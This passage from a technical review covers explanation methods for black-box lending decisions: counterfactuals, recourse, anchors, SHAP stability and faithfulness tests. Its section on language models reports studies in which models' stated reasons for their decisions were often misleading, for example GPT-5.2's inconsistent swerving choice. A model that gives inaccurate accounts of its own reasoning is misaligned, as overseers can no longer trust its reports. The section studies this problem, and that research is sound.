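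Wachter and colleagues use a small neural network to show how much the choice of distance matters. The network predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a plain squared distance, the search tended to change earlier grades, which have a short scale, and moved one student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the weighted distance, it left grades unchanged and changed the exam score. It also changed race to white for the two black students in the example, which showed that the network used race, but it changed only the exam score for the three white students. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

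### Realistic changes and several alternatives

The closest input with a different decision may describe an impossible person, such as a ten-year-old with a doctorate, an example from Karolczak and Stefanowski's *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026). One remedy is FACE, which Bodria and colleagues describe. It connects the records in a dataset into a graph and looks for a short path to a record with the desired decision, passing through regions with many records.

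A realistic input may still be out of a particular person's reach. REASONX, the query system built by State and colleagues, lets users state such limits as constraints, for example that a birthplace must stay the same, that age can only rise, or that some features may change only as a result of changes in others. Users can add or remove a constraint and run the query again.

Methods such as DiCE return several counterfactuals and try to make them differ from one another. REASONX does this by choosing a set S that minimises

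λ × (average distance from the case to the members of S) − (average distance between members of S)

where λ now sets the weight on staying close to the case, and the second average includes each member's zero distance from itself. Suppose the applicant in the example refusal wants two alternatives, distance is the number of changed features, and λ is 0.5. "Long history" and "unflagged postcode" are each one change from the applicant and two from each other, which gives 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5. Replacing either with "both changes" gives 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the formula picks the two single changes.

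State and colleagues compared REASONX with DiCE on 100 people from US census data. Using a surrogate tree of depth three, REASONX found alternatives at an average distance of 0.065 from the person, compared with 0.821 for the nearest of DiCE's five alternatives. Forbidding changes to race and sex hardly affected REASONX's distance. However, REASONX found alternatives for only 96 of the 100 people, while DiCE found them for everyone. A change that alters the surrogate's decision may also fail to alter the black box's, so REASONX tests its alternatives on the black box and reports how often they succeed.

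REASONX also found more alternatives when the surrogate tree was deeper, about four per person at depth three and 14 at depth five. Günther and colleagues call the closest input with a different decision a strong counterfactual and any input with a different decision a weak one. Practical search programs guarantee only the weak kind, so "the smallest change" in a letter may be only the smallest the program found.

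*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason. In the ordinary sense of these words, a long history is sufficient to reverse the example refusal but not necessary, since an unflagged postcode would also reverse it. An applicant who is told only about the long history could easily think it is the only way to get a loan.

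### Recourse and causal knowledge

Recourse means the steps a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) separates explaining why a lender refused a loan from recommending how to get one in future. A counterfactual can correctly explain the refusal but still be a bad recommendation, because it assumes that all other features stay the same.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) illustrates this with a model that uses income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job earns more but starts again at zero months of employment, so the lender may refuse again. An applicant who waits for a raise improves both income and length of employment, so a smaller increase in income may be enough. The example lender has the same problem. Moving to an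 unflagged postcode would bring the applicant to 50 points, but if the move meant taking a low-paid job, the score would fall to 30.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) therefore treats an action as an intervention, which changes one feature directly and others through its effects. The calculation uses a structural causal model, which has an equation for each feature in terms of its causes and a remainder specific to the person:

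1. Work out the person's remainders from their current features.
2. Set the features that the person would act on to their new values.
3. Recalculate every feature that depends on them, keeping the remainders.
4. Run the black box on the result.

Suppose another lender approves applicants whose income and savings add up to at least £54,000. An applicant earns £30,000 and has £11,000 in savings, and their savings follow the equation savings = 0.3 × income + £2,000. Earning £10,000 more would be enough for approval, because their savings would also rise by £3,000. A method that ignores the link between income and savings would recommend earning £13,000 more.

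The recommendation can fail if the equation is wrong. If savings actually rise by 20% of extra income, the applicant who earns £10,000 more reaches £53,000 and the lender refuses again. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. They propose recommending actions that succeed with high probability, which can be found either by averaging over many plausible equations or by estimating the average effect on similar people.

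Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and explain, and because one purpose of a counterfactual is to help people find errors in their data. Their reasoning holds for that purpose, since correcting a wrongly recorded postcode doesn't change the applicant's income. But an applicant deciding whether to move house would also need to know how moving might affect their income.

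Even perfect causal knowledge may not produce a usable recommendation. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) looked for the easiest action that reverses the decision, that the person can carry out, and that leads to a plausible profile. They used artificial loan data with known causal equations and four changeable features: income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. A search program given the equations found such an action for 95.9% of applicants when they could change all four features, but for 79.6% when they could change only three, 53.9% with two and 22% with one.

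A faster program that discouraged implausible profiles without forbidding them still found recourse for 83.6% of applicants who could change only one feature. But only 25.8% of the resulting profiles were at least as likely, given the data, as the applicant's current one. Budde and colleagues chose the changeable features at random, so the percentages may differ for real applicants. Even so, these results are a reason to ask people what they can change before promising that everyone has a way to get a loan.

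### What happens when the model is updated

By the time an applicant has made the changes needed for recourse, the lender may have a new model. State and colleagues simulated this by splitting the census data in half and training a tree on each half with the same settings. For one person, the first tree predicted a high income once capital gains exceeded 5,095.5, while the second required more than 5,119. If that person had raised their capital gains just enough to pass the first tree's threshold, the second tree would not have predicted a high income.

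The first tree also shows why a recommendation should give a range. Its prediction for this person was high between 5,095.5 and 5,316.5 and above 7,055.5, but not between those ranges. A person who went somewhat beyond the recommended change would have lost the high prediction.

Changes that alter the prediction without altering the real outcome are especially likely to stop working. Suppose again that applicants with a long history repay and nobody else does. Moving to an unflagged postcode would then get an applicant the loan without making repayment any more likely. If enough people moved and then defaulted, a retrained model could stop counting an unflagged postcode in an applicant's favour. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, propose recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome.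 This protects the lender as well as the applicant, but it requires knowing what causes repayment, which is harder than predicting it.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) turns this concern into a requirement. Recourse is performatively valid if the retrained model accepts everyone the old model would accept after acting on the recourse. This must hold whatever share of the new training data comes from people who acted.

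Advice can fail even if the model stays the same, because applicants may compete for a limited number of loans. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) studies this situation. Suppose the example lender can fund only 375 loans and gives them to the highest scorers. If all 125 people with the same features as the refused applicant in the example moved to unflagged postcodes, they would score 50. Another 125 people already score 50, so 250 people would compete for the 125 loans left after the higher scorers got theirs, and half would get nothing. If the first 125 had built long histories instead, they would score 70 and get loans, but the 125 people who already scored 50 would lose theirs.

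A score well above the cutoff gives an applicant some protection if the lender later raises the cutoff. If it rose from 50 to 60, an unflagged postcode would no longer be enough for the applicant, but a long history still would be. A search for the smallest change in score would return the postcode change, even though it is the less robust option.

### Rules for one decision: anchors and LORE

An anchor is a rule that fits the case and nearly always leads to the same decision, whatever the values of the features it leaves out. Two figures describe it:

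coverage = share of all people who satisfy the rule

precision = share of those people who get the same decision as the case

For the example refusal, the rule "short history and flagged postcode" covers 25% of applicants and has a precision of 100%. "Short history" alone covers 50% of applicants, but its precision is 75%, because the lender approves applicants with a short history if they have a high income and an unflagged postcode.

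The Anchors algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. It estimates each rule's precision by running the black box on altered copies of the case, and uses most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. It stops when a rule reaches the precision the user asked for. In the lender example, a user who asks for 95% gets the rule with both conditions. At 70%, either "short history" or "flagged postcode" is enough, since each has a precision of 75%. If the algorithm returns only "short history", the applicant may never learn that the postcode mattered.

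Precision also varies between groups. The rule "short history" correctly predicts refusal for 60% of the people it covers in group A and 90% in group B, where flagged postcodes are more common. A member of group A who reads the overall figure of 75% will overestimate how often people in their group with a short history are refused.

Anchors can be very narrow. Bodria and colleagues explained a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. For one person predicted to earn more than that, the anchor had five conditions, a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of only 0.01. This rule describes so few people that it comes close to restating the case. For someone predicted to earn less, an anchor with two conditions, on education and marital status, had a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.37.

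LORE (local rule-based explainer) produces a rule and counterfactuals together:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidate records, generates artificial neighbours of the case.
2. The black box labels them.
3. A learning algorithm fits a small decision tree to the labels.
4. The path that the case follows through the tree becomes the rule, and paths to the other decision become counterfactual rules.

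The order in which a tree asks its questions affects what appears to be a reason for the decision. For the example lender, a tree that asks about income, then history, then postcode gives the rule "high income, short history and flagged postcode, so refuse". Its counterfactual rules are "high income and long history" and "high income, short history and unflagged postcode". These rules are correct, but a reader of the refusal rule might think that a high income counted against the applicant. A tree that asked about history and postcode first would give a shorter refusal rule that leaves out income.

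On the census data, one of LORE's counterfactual rules was "Occupation < −0.34". The number is a code for a type of job, so someone would have to translate it before the rule could be useful. Bodria and colleagues also measured how much explanations changed between similar cases, relative to the difference between the cases. For one model of German borrowers, the average was 726 for LORE, 121 for Anchors and 26 for LIME. These figures depend on how researchers turn a rule into numbers, so the comparison with LIME is doubtful. The comparison between LORE and Anchors is fairer because both produce rules, and suggests that applicants with similar records could get quite different rules from LORE.

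REASONX can also take rules from a surrogate tree for the whole model. When State and colleagues asked for 95% precision on the census data, the rules from a tree of depth three averaged 97.9% precision and 69.4% coverage. Anchors fell short of the requested precision, averaging 93.0%, with 17.4% coverage. But REASONX gave no rule for 30 of the 100 people, whereas Anchors always gave one. If those 30 cases were the difficult ones, the averages make REASONX look better than it is.

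### Prototypes and similar cases

A prototype is a record that represents many similar ones. According to Bodria and colleagues, it can be a real training record, the centre of a cluster or an artificial record. MMD-critic, a method from 2016, selects prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the whole dataset, then adds "criticisms", records that the prototypes represent badly. Without the criticisms, a reader might assume that the typical cases cover the full range.

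The example lender's prototype for approval is its most central approved applicant, measured by how many features differ between applicants. This applicant has a high income, a long history and an unflagged postcode. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest that prototypes make safer targets for recourse than counterfactuals, which often leave a person barely above the cutoff. This prototype scores 80, which is 30 points above the cutoff, but reaching it would take two changes when one is enough for approval.

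A similar case with the opposite decision can reveal more than a typical one. The applicant in the example refusal could be shown an approved applicant who also has a high income and a short history, and who differs only in postcode.

For tables with many columns, Karolczak and Stefanowski prefer prototypical parts, which are typical combinations of a few feature values. For example, an income of $15,000–25,000 with debt above $5,000 could represent financial instability. People can't take in a row of 500 values at once, but most can judge whether such a combination is a sensible reason to refuse an applicant. Prototypical parts can also reveal that a model relies on a bad reason, such as applicants' ID numbers.

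Their paper argues for a research programme and doesn't test a method. They acknowledge that no existing method for tables finds such parts automatically across different fields, and that the claimed benefits for users remain largely unproven in applied settings. They cite a study in which people preferred examples to feature attributions, but it used images, text and audio, so the result may not carry over to loan records. Showing real records also creates a privacy risk, because a lender would disclose one borrower's personal data to another. Artificial prototypes would reduce this risk but would have to stay faithful to the real data.

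### Who should choose among correct explanations

A lender that reports only the smallest change that would reverse a decision must first choose how to measure the size of a change. Barocas and colleagues point out that no scale derived from the training data can determine whether earning $5,000 more is a smaller change than staying in a job six months longer. The effort depends on the applicant, since one would need six months of exhausting work to get the raise, while another could get it by changing jobs tomorrow.

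They also warn that choosing what to disclose gives the lender power it may use for its own benefit. If the example lender sold a credit card for building a credit history, it would profit from telling applicants that their history was too short. Even a well-meaning lender would have to guess what is best for each applicant or collect more private information to find out.

Letting applicants choose avoids much of this. Budde and colleagues propose asking people beforehand which features they can change and how hard each change would be. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, would let applicants test a limited number of their own changes. The limit matters to lenders because, as Barocas and colleagues note, enough answers reveal the model. Eight shared answers would reveal the example lender's model.

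However, a serious drawback of choosing explanations by what applicants can change is that this can hide the effect of postcode. If an applicant cannot move house, the lender could have a good reason to leave postcode out of the explanation. In fact, the lender can explain all 625 of its refusals without mentioning postcode. It can tell the applicant in the example refusal to build a long history. It can tell people with low income to raise it and, if they also have a short history and a flagged postcode, to build a long history as well. Every letter would be true and would describe a smallest possible set of changes, even though postcode accounts for the whole approval gap between groups A and B.

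The choice of changes should therefore depend on the purpose of the explanation. If the purpose is advice, the applicant should choose, since only the applicant knows how hard each change would be. Huang and Grote treat judging whether the decision was proper as a separate purpose, and for that the lender should disclose every smallest change, including those that nobody can act on. The example lender would then have to mention postcode in 250 letters, 200 of them to members of group B.

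An auditor can check this without relying on the lender's selection. With 20 yes-or-no features, testing every change of one or two features takes 210 queries per refusal. The auditor can then compare how often each feature appears in the full list and in the letters.

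## Checking whether an explanation is true to the model

An auditor of a real black box usually has no readable formula to check an explanation against, so the auditor has to test faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation of one decision reflects what the model did. The easiest tests, which come first, are repeating the run, varying the settings and comparing methods. These can show that an explanation is unreliable, but they can't confirm that it is faithful, because a method may give the same wrong answer every time. Tests against the model and tests with readers take more work.

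### Repeating the run

KernelSHAP usually draws its reference records at random, so two runs for the same applicant can give different explanations. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the applicant fixed, drew five sets of 100 reference records and compared every pair of runs. In one example from a dataset of German borrowers, the model predicted with high confidence that the applicant was a bad risk. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another.

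How often the top feature changes between runs depends on the data. For a neural network trained on data from 45,000 borrowers, it differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On the German data, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. The researchers also measured the distance between attributions, and almost no pair differed by more than their randomised benchmark. An explanation can therefore pass a check based on this distance even if its top feature keeps changing.

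In the example refusal, income contributes +12.5 and history −12.5 when all 1,000 applicants are used as the reference, an exact tie in size. With 100 randomly drawn reference records, each value would typically shift by about 1.3 points, so either feature could come first. Two runs would disagree about the top feature roughly half the time, and a larger sample would not break the tie. But if the lender's letter lists only features that lowered the score, history (−12.5) would come ahead of postcode (−5) in nearly every run. The auditor should therefore test the stability of the explanation in the form the reader will see.

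Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results across several runs instead of the result of a single run. One run for 9,000 borrowers took them about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so an auditor might repeat the run only for a sample of decisions.

### Varying the settings

The next check is to change a setting that another competent analyst might have chosen differently. For the example refusal, changing either LIME's width or SHAP's reference population altered the ranking.

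This check also catches explanations that are stable only because they repeat the same questionable choice. Hwang and colleagues replaced random reference records with a few cluster centres, which made repeated runs much more alike. They then compared the results with explanations that used all the training records. For a decision tree, 89% of the cluster-based explanations differed from the full version by more than the study's threshold for the top three features, compared with only 6% of those using random reference records. Cluster centres define a different comparison, so these differences are not strictly errors, but a lender that reported only how stable the explanations were would mislead readers.

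Another variation is to change the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings for pairs of models that made the same predictions. Across 24 datasets, 35.4% of pairs had a rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings agreed more between models of the same type than between models of different types, partly because a tree can represent interactions and a linear model cannot.

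Explanations that disagree in this way can both be correct, each for its own model. Suppose a tree reproduces all the example lender's decisions, outputting 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. For the example refusal, the tree's SHAP values give history and postcode equal weight, while those for the lender's score give history much more weight. An auditor who can only explain a replica therefore cannot present the result as an explanation of the lender's model, even if every decision matches.

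### Comparing methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order and in which direction. The simplest of the paper's six measures is

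feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same sign, the same rank or both.

The researchers then compared six methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposing rankings (a negative correlation) for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features instead of seven. When practitioners saw conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on, in 86% of their answers they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know.

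Before choosing between two methods, an auditor should check that they compute the same thing. Sarpong and Commey recommend first confirming that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions. For the example refusal, LIME with equal weights gives history +20, while SHAP gives −12.5. The signs differ because LIME measures how much a long history adds to the output, while SHAP measures how much this applicant's short history lowers it. Multiplying each LIME coefficient by the applicant's value minus the average gives +15, −10 and −5 for income, history and postcode, which is close to SHAP's +12.5, −12.5 and −5. The remaining difference comes from the bonus for combining income and history.

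Agreement between methods is weak evidence too. Methods that query the model on the same unrealistic inputs can share the same error.

### Testing against the model

A more direct test changes the input and checks whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Let s be a number that rises with the model's support for the decision being explained. For a refusal, s could be the negative of the lender's score. Let x be the applicant's record and R the set of features that the explanation names. Three common measures follow.

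- Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict changes in s. Lower is better.

infidelity = average over changes d of [φ·d − (s(x) − s(x − d))]²

- Sufficiency measures how much support the decision loses when only the named features keep their values. Lower is better.

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

- Comprehensiveness measures how much support the decision loses without the named features. Higher is better.

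comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

In the first formula, φ·d is each feature's attribution times its change, summed over all features. In a table of records, removing a feature means replacing its value with a reference value, such as an approved applicant's.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Its example is a model with four yes-or-no features and a case that scores 20. The last two measures use the two features with the highest attributions.

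| Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first predicts exactly what happens when any single feature is removed, but keeping only its two top features gives a score of just 1. A larger sample would not change these results, because they contain no random error.

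A single measure can rank two explanations differently depending on which input changes it tests. For the example refusal, the true effects of changing income, history and postcode one at a time are 20, 30 and −10, while LIME with equal weights gives attributions of 30, 20 and −10. If the test changes one feature at a time, the true effects, used as attributions, have an infidelity of 0 and the LIME attributions have 66.7. If the test uses all seven other possible inputs equally, the infidelities are 114.3 and 57.1, so the LIME attributions rank as more faithful.

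The ranking of features also depends on whether the test measures changes in the score or in the decision. Changing this applicant's history moves the score by 30 points and changing the postcode moves it by 10, so a test on scores ranks history first. Either change alone reverses the refusal, so the two tie if the test uses decisions instead.

Let s be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and take the reference values from an approved applicant with high income, a long history and an unflagged postcode. An explanation that names only the short history has a comprehensiveness of 1, the best possible, because removing it reverses the decision. Its sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible, because the lender would approve someone whose only disadvantage was a short history. Naming only the postcode gives the same results. An explanation that names both features has the best possible score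 on both measures.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the measures conflict because it is often unclear what an explanation claims. A list of features might mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. The paper rewrites eight measures in a common form to show three choices: which altered inputs to use, which responses support the explanation and how to combine the results. Each choice must be justified by the question the explanation answers, the rules on what it must disclose or the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers applied this to a US bank's procedure for selecting refusal reasons, they could justify comparing applicants with someone near the approval cutoff, but they could not justify a particular way of dividing credit for interactions between features.

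This approach narrows the choice of measure, though not always to one. A test on decisions suits a letter that should help the applicant get a loan, while a test on scores suits a validator who wants to know what would happen at a different cutoff. Auditors should record their choice and the reason before they see any results, so that nobody can choose a measure because the explanations pass it.

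### Benchmark results on tabular data

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the output changes. Faithfulness, scored from −1 to 1, measures how well the attributions match changes in the output when features are altered. Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes after small changes to the input. The table gives the range of averages across bands of model performance, for cases that all the models classified correctly.

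| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Feature ablation leads partly because the test works the same way as the method, by altering features and measuring the effect on the output. The three methods scored almost the same on a second measure, which removes features cumulatively, starting with the most important.

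LIME was generally the most stable method but the least faithful, so a stable explanation is not necessarily faithful. Its low faithfulness may be due to the settings, because the researchers used a very narrow kernel width and only 200 altered copies of each case. KernelSHAP also used only 200 samples, which is few for datasets averaging 93 features, so some of its instability could be random variation between runs.

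Averages can also hide rare failures. Feature ablation was usually stable, but in one set of cases that every model got wrong, its largest change was 72.6. An auditor should look at the worst cases as well as the typical ones, since each applicant receives only one explanation.

Some benchmarks use artificial data for which researchers can work out the true attributions. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used such data to test five methods, including a new one it proposes. It also tested them on real data about income and credit card default by removing the features each method ranked highest and retraining the model. The results on real data were close, and no method dominated. Retraining produces a different model, so this test shows which features help predict the outcome but reveals less about how the original model used them.

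### Differences between groups

An average can also hide worse explanations for one group, as happened with the fidelity of surrogates. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites earlier work that found systematically lower explanation quality for demographic minorities. It also describes a separate problem, in which two applicants who differ only in their group get the same decision but different reasons. For example, one explanation might give more weight to debt and the other to income.

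If two applicants differ only in group but get different reasons, the difference could come from the model or from the explanation method. The example lender ignores group, but SHAP still gives such applicants different reasons when it fills in missing features based on their correlations with known ones. An auditor who can query the model should change only the group and see whether the score changes.

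The format of an explanation can also favour one group. Suppose the example lender gives each refused applicant a single reason, and an auditor counts the reason as adequate if fixing it would reverse the decision. No single reason is adequate for applicants with low income, a short history and a flagged postcode, because they need at least two changes. These applicants make up 25 of the 275 refused in group A (9%) and 100 of the 350 refused in group B (29%). Allowing two reasons would remove the difference.

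### What a reader can infer

An explanation can be perfectly faithful but useless, such as "The model refused you because its output was a refusal." Günther and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring explanations to be informative. The formal definition in the November 2026 version of their paper uses three sets of models.

- F contains every model that the reader considers possible, such as all trees with at most three levels.
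- F_predict contains the models in F that give the applicant the same output.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the same explanation would also be correct.

An explanation is informative if

probability over samples S [F_explain allows fewer patterns of outputs on S than F_predict] > 0

where S is a random sample of other people. The explanation has to rule out at least one pattern that the prediction left open.

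If a reader knows only about the example refusal and that the lender uses three yes-or-no features, the other seven rows of the lender's table could have any of 2⁷ = 128 patterns of decisions. Learning that an unflagged postcode would have led to approval fills in one more row and leaves 64 patterns. The explanation is informative because that row contains an eighth of all applicants. With continuous features such as exact income, a random sample would almost never contain the one profile that the explanation describes. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, the reader cannot use the decision for that profile to infer anyone else's with certainty.

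The theorems show when this problem arises for four types of explanation. They assume continuous features.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope of the score at the applicant's values) | All differentiable functions, even if their slope is limited | The slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP values | Trees of any depth, and sums of such trees with one feature each | The tree's depth has a known limit |
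| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule's precision is below 100% | The precision is 100%, or the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions, if it is merely some input with a different decision | It is the closest such input, or the tree's depth has a known limit |

A gradient is uninformative for a flexible model because a tiny wiggle near the applicant can change the slope there without changing the output for anyone in the sample. Even a nearly straight line can have such wiggles. If the slope cannot change abruptly, however, it limits what the outputs can be for people close to the applicant.

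An anchor with 96% precision allows exceptions for 4% of the people it covers. In a deep tree, those exceptions can fall anywhere, so any particular finite sample of people might consist entirely of exceptions. This can't happen with 100% precision.

The closest counterfactual is informative because everyone nearer to the applicant than that counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant. A lender can also make an ordinary counterfactual informative by reporting the counterfactual's score and a limit on how quickly the model's score can change. People close enough to the counterfactual must then get the same decision as the counterfactual.

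Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors the proof requires that the rules do not overlap. The results also hold when the firm is honest and computes everything exactly. Presenting the explanations better cannot add the missing information.

The theorems don't show that explanations are false or useless. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can help with debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. The theorems also cover only what a reader can conclude with certainty. An explanation may still help a reader guess better if real models tend to be simpler than the most complex ones allowed, but the researchers leave such probable conclusions to future work. An auditor who cannot get a limit on the model's complexity can query the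 model directly about nearby cases.

### Testing with readers

Even a faithful and informative explanation can mislead its reader. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes ways to test whether readers can predict the model's outputs, notice its errors, make more accurate decisions or trust it to the right degree. It also cites evidence that people can misinterpret explanations they find very easy to understand.

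Noticing errors is the most relevant test for an audit. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes a good design for it. The researchers trained a model of bicycle demand on data with some records left out, so that it made systematic errors for certain feature values. Participants had to find the ranges where this model differed most from one trained on the full data, so knowing when people like to cycle was not enough to succeed. An auditor could similarly plant a flaw in a copy of a lending model and see whether loan officers find it using the explanations.

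Other experiments have had mostly discouraging results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people assessed claims with advice from an AI system. Some saw no explanation, some saw reasons for the system's verdict, and some saw reasons for its uncertainty. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong advice (p = 0.31), although participants rated both types of explanation as more helpful than none. Some participants found errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence, but a refused applicant can rarely make that comparison.

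*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with a model, whether or not the model was right. One proposed reason is that explanations rarely help people verify the answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites an experiment in which people treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the model was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A survey of user satisfaction could therefore favour the explanations that cause the most mistakes.

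Omissions may be especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers put errors into a model's written reasoning. People who agreed with the model's output tended to trust flawed reasoning, and they found missing steps harder to detect than other errors. If a letter about the example refusal mentions the short history but leaves out the postcode, the applicant has no false statement to spot. Much of this research used written explanations from language models, so the size of these effects in lending is uncertain.

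### Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

A language model that makes a decision can also write an explanation of it. Such an explanation is easy to obtain and often convincing, but the model generates it the same way it generates all its text, so an auditor should test it like any other explanation.

If the model suggests a change that would have reversed its decision, the auditor can make that change to the input and ask again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the second question must be asked in a new conversation, because the earlier answer could influence the new one. It concludes that these counterfactuals are unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures how small the change is and how well it matches the evidence people marked as relevant. An explanation that matches human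 judgment poorly can still be faithful, since the model may have relied on evidence that no person would have chosen.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether stated reasons help an observer predict a model's other decisions. They gave 18 language models records from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease and income, and collected each model's decision and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its decision on a similar record that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

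normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means that the explanation allows perfect prediction, and 0 means that it doesn't help.

The same measure can be applied to a letter explaining the example refusal. Suppose a reader has to predict the decisions for the three applicants who each differ from the refused applicant in a single feature. Without an explanation, the reader assumes that all three are refused and is right about one. If the letter gives the short history as the only reason, the reader predicts two decisions correctly, a gain of (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.5. If the letter says that either a long history or an unflagged postcode would have prevented the refusal, the reader predicts all three correctly, a gain of 1.

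For the language models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. These gains are compatible with the theorems on informativeness, since an explanation can improve predictions on average without making any of them certain. But most of the gain did not depend on special knowledge of the model's own reasoning. When the researchers instead used an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the average gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The differences were smaller for the other four families.

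Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the model's next decision wrong after reading them. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The study tested leading models from late 2025, so these rates may not hold for the newer models that have replaced them.

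*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models, partly because similarity between inputs is not a stable basis for testing them. Models' inconsistent answers did limit the gain that Mayne and colleagues could measure. For Qwen3-32B, even an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question could have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

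In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used relevant features and were not mainly hiding social bias. However, the tests gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not apply to a system whose owner has instructed it to hide its reasons.

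## Using a transparent model instead of explaining a black box

Auditors have to test an explanation of a black box because it is separate from the model and may not match it. A transparent model is its own explanation, since a person who reads it is reading the calculation that made the decision. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use transparent models instead of explained black boxes. Whether this is practical for lenders depends mainly on how well transparent models predict.

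### Points-based scorecards

A scorecard adds up points for facts about a person and compares the total with a cutoff. Statistical credit scoring dates from 1941, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Developers traditionally divide each feature into ranges, such as income bands, and give each range its own points. According to *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026), some older scorecards came from panels of experts, and others from rounding the weights of a logistic regression to whole numbers.

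Rounding tends to make a scorecard less accurate, so newer methods search for the best whole numbers directly. One of them, RiskSLIM, chooses points between −10 and 10 for each feature to minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ × totalᵢ)) + λ × number of features with non-zero points

where totalᵢ is the points total of record i, and yᵢ is 1 if the predicted event happened and −1 if it did not. The first part is the error that logistic regression minimises, and λ is a penalty for each feature used. Rudin shows a RiskSLIM scorecard that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five yes-or-no items about age and earlier arrests, each worth 1 or −1 point. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

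The example lender could replace its secret formula with this scorecard:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Everyone starts with | 25 |
| High income | +30 |
| Long credit history | +20 |
| Flagged postcode | −10 |
| Approve at | 50 or more |

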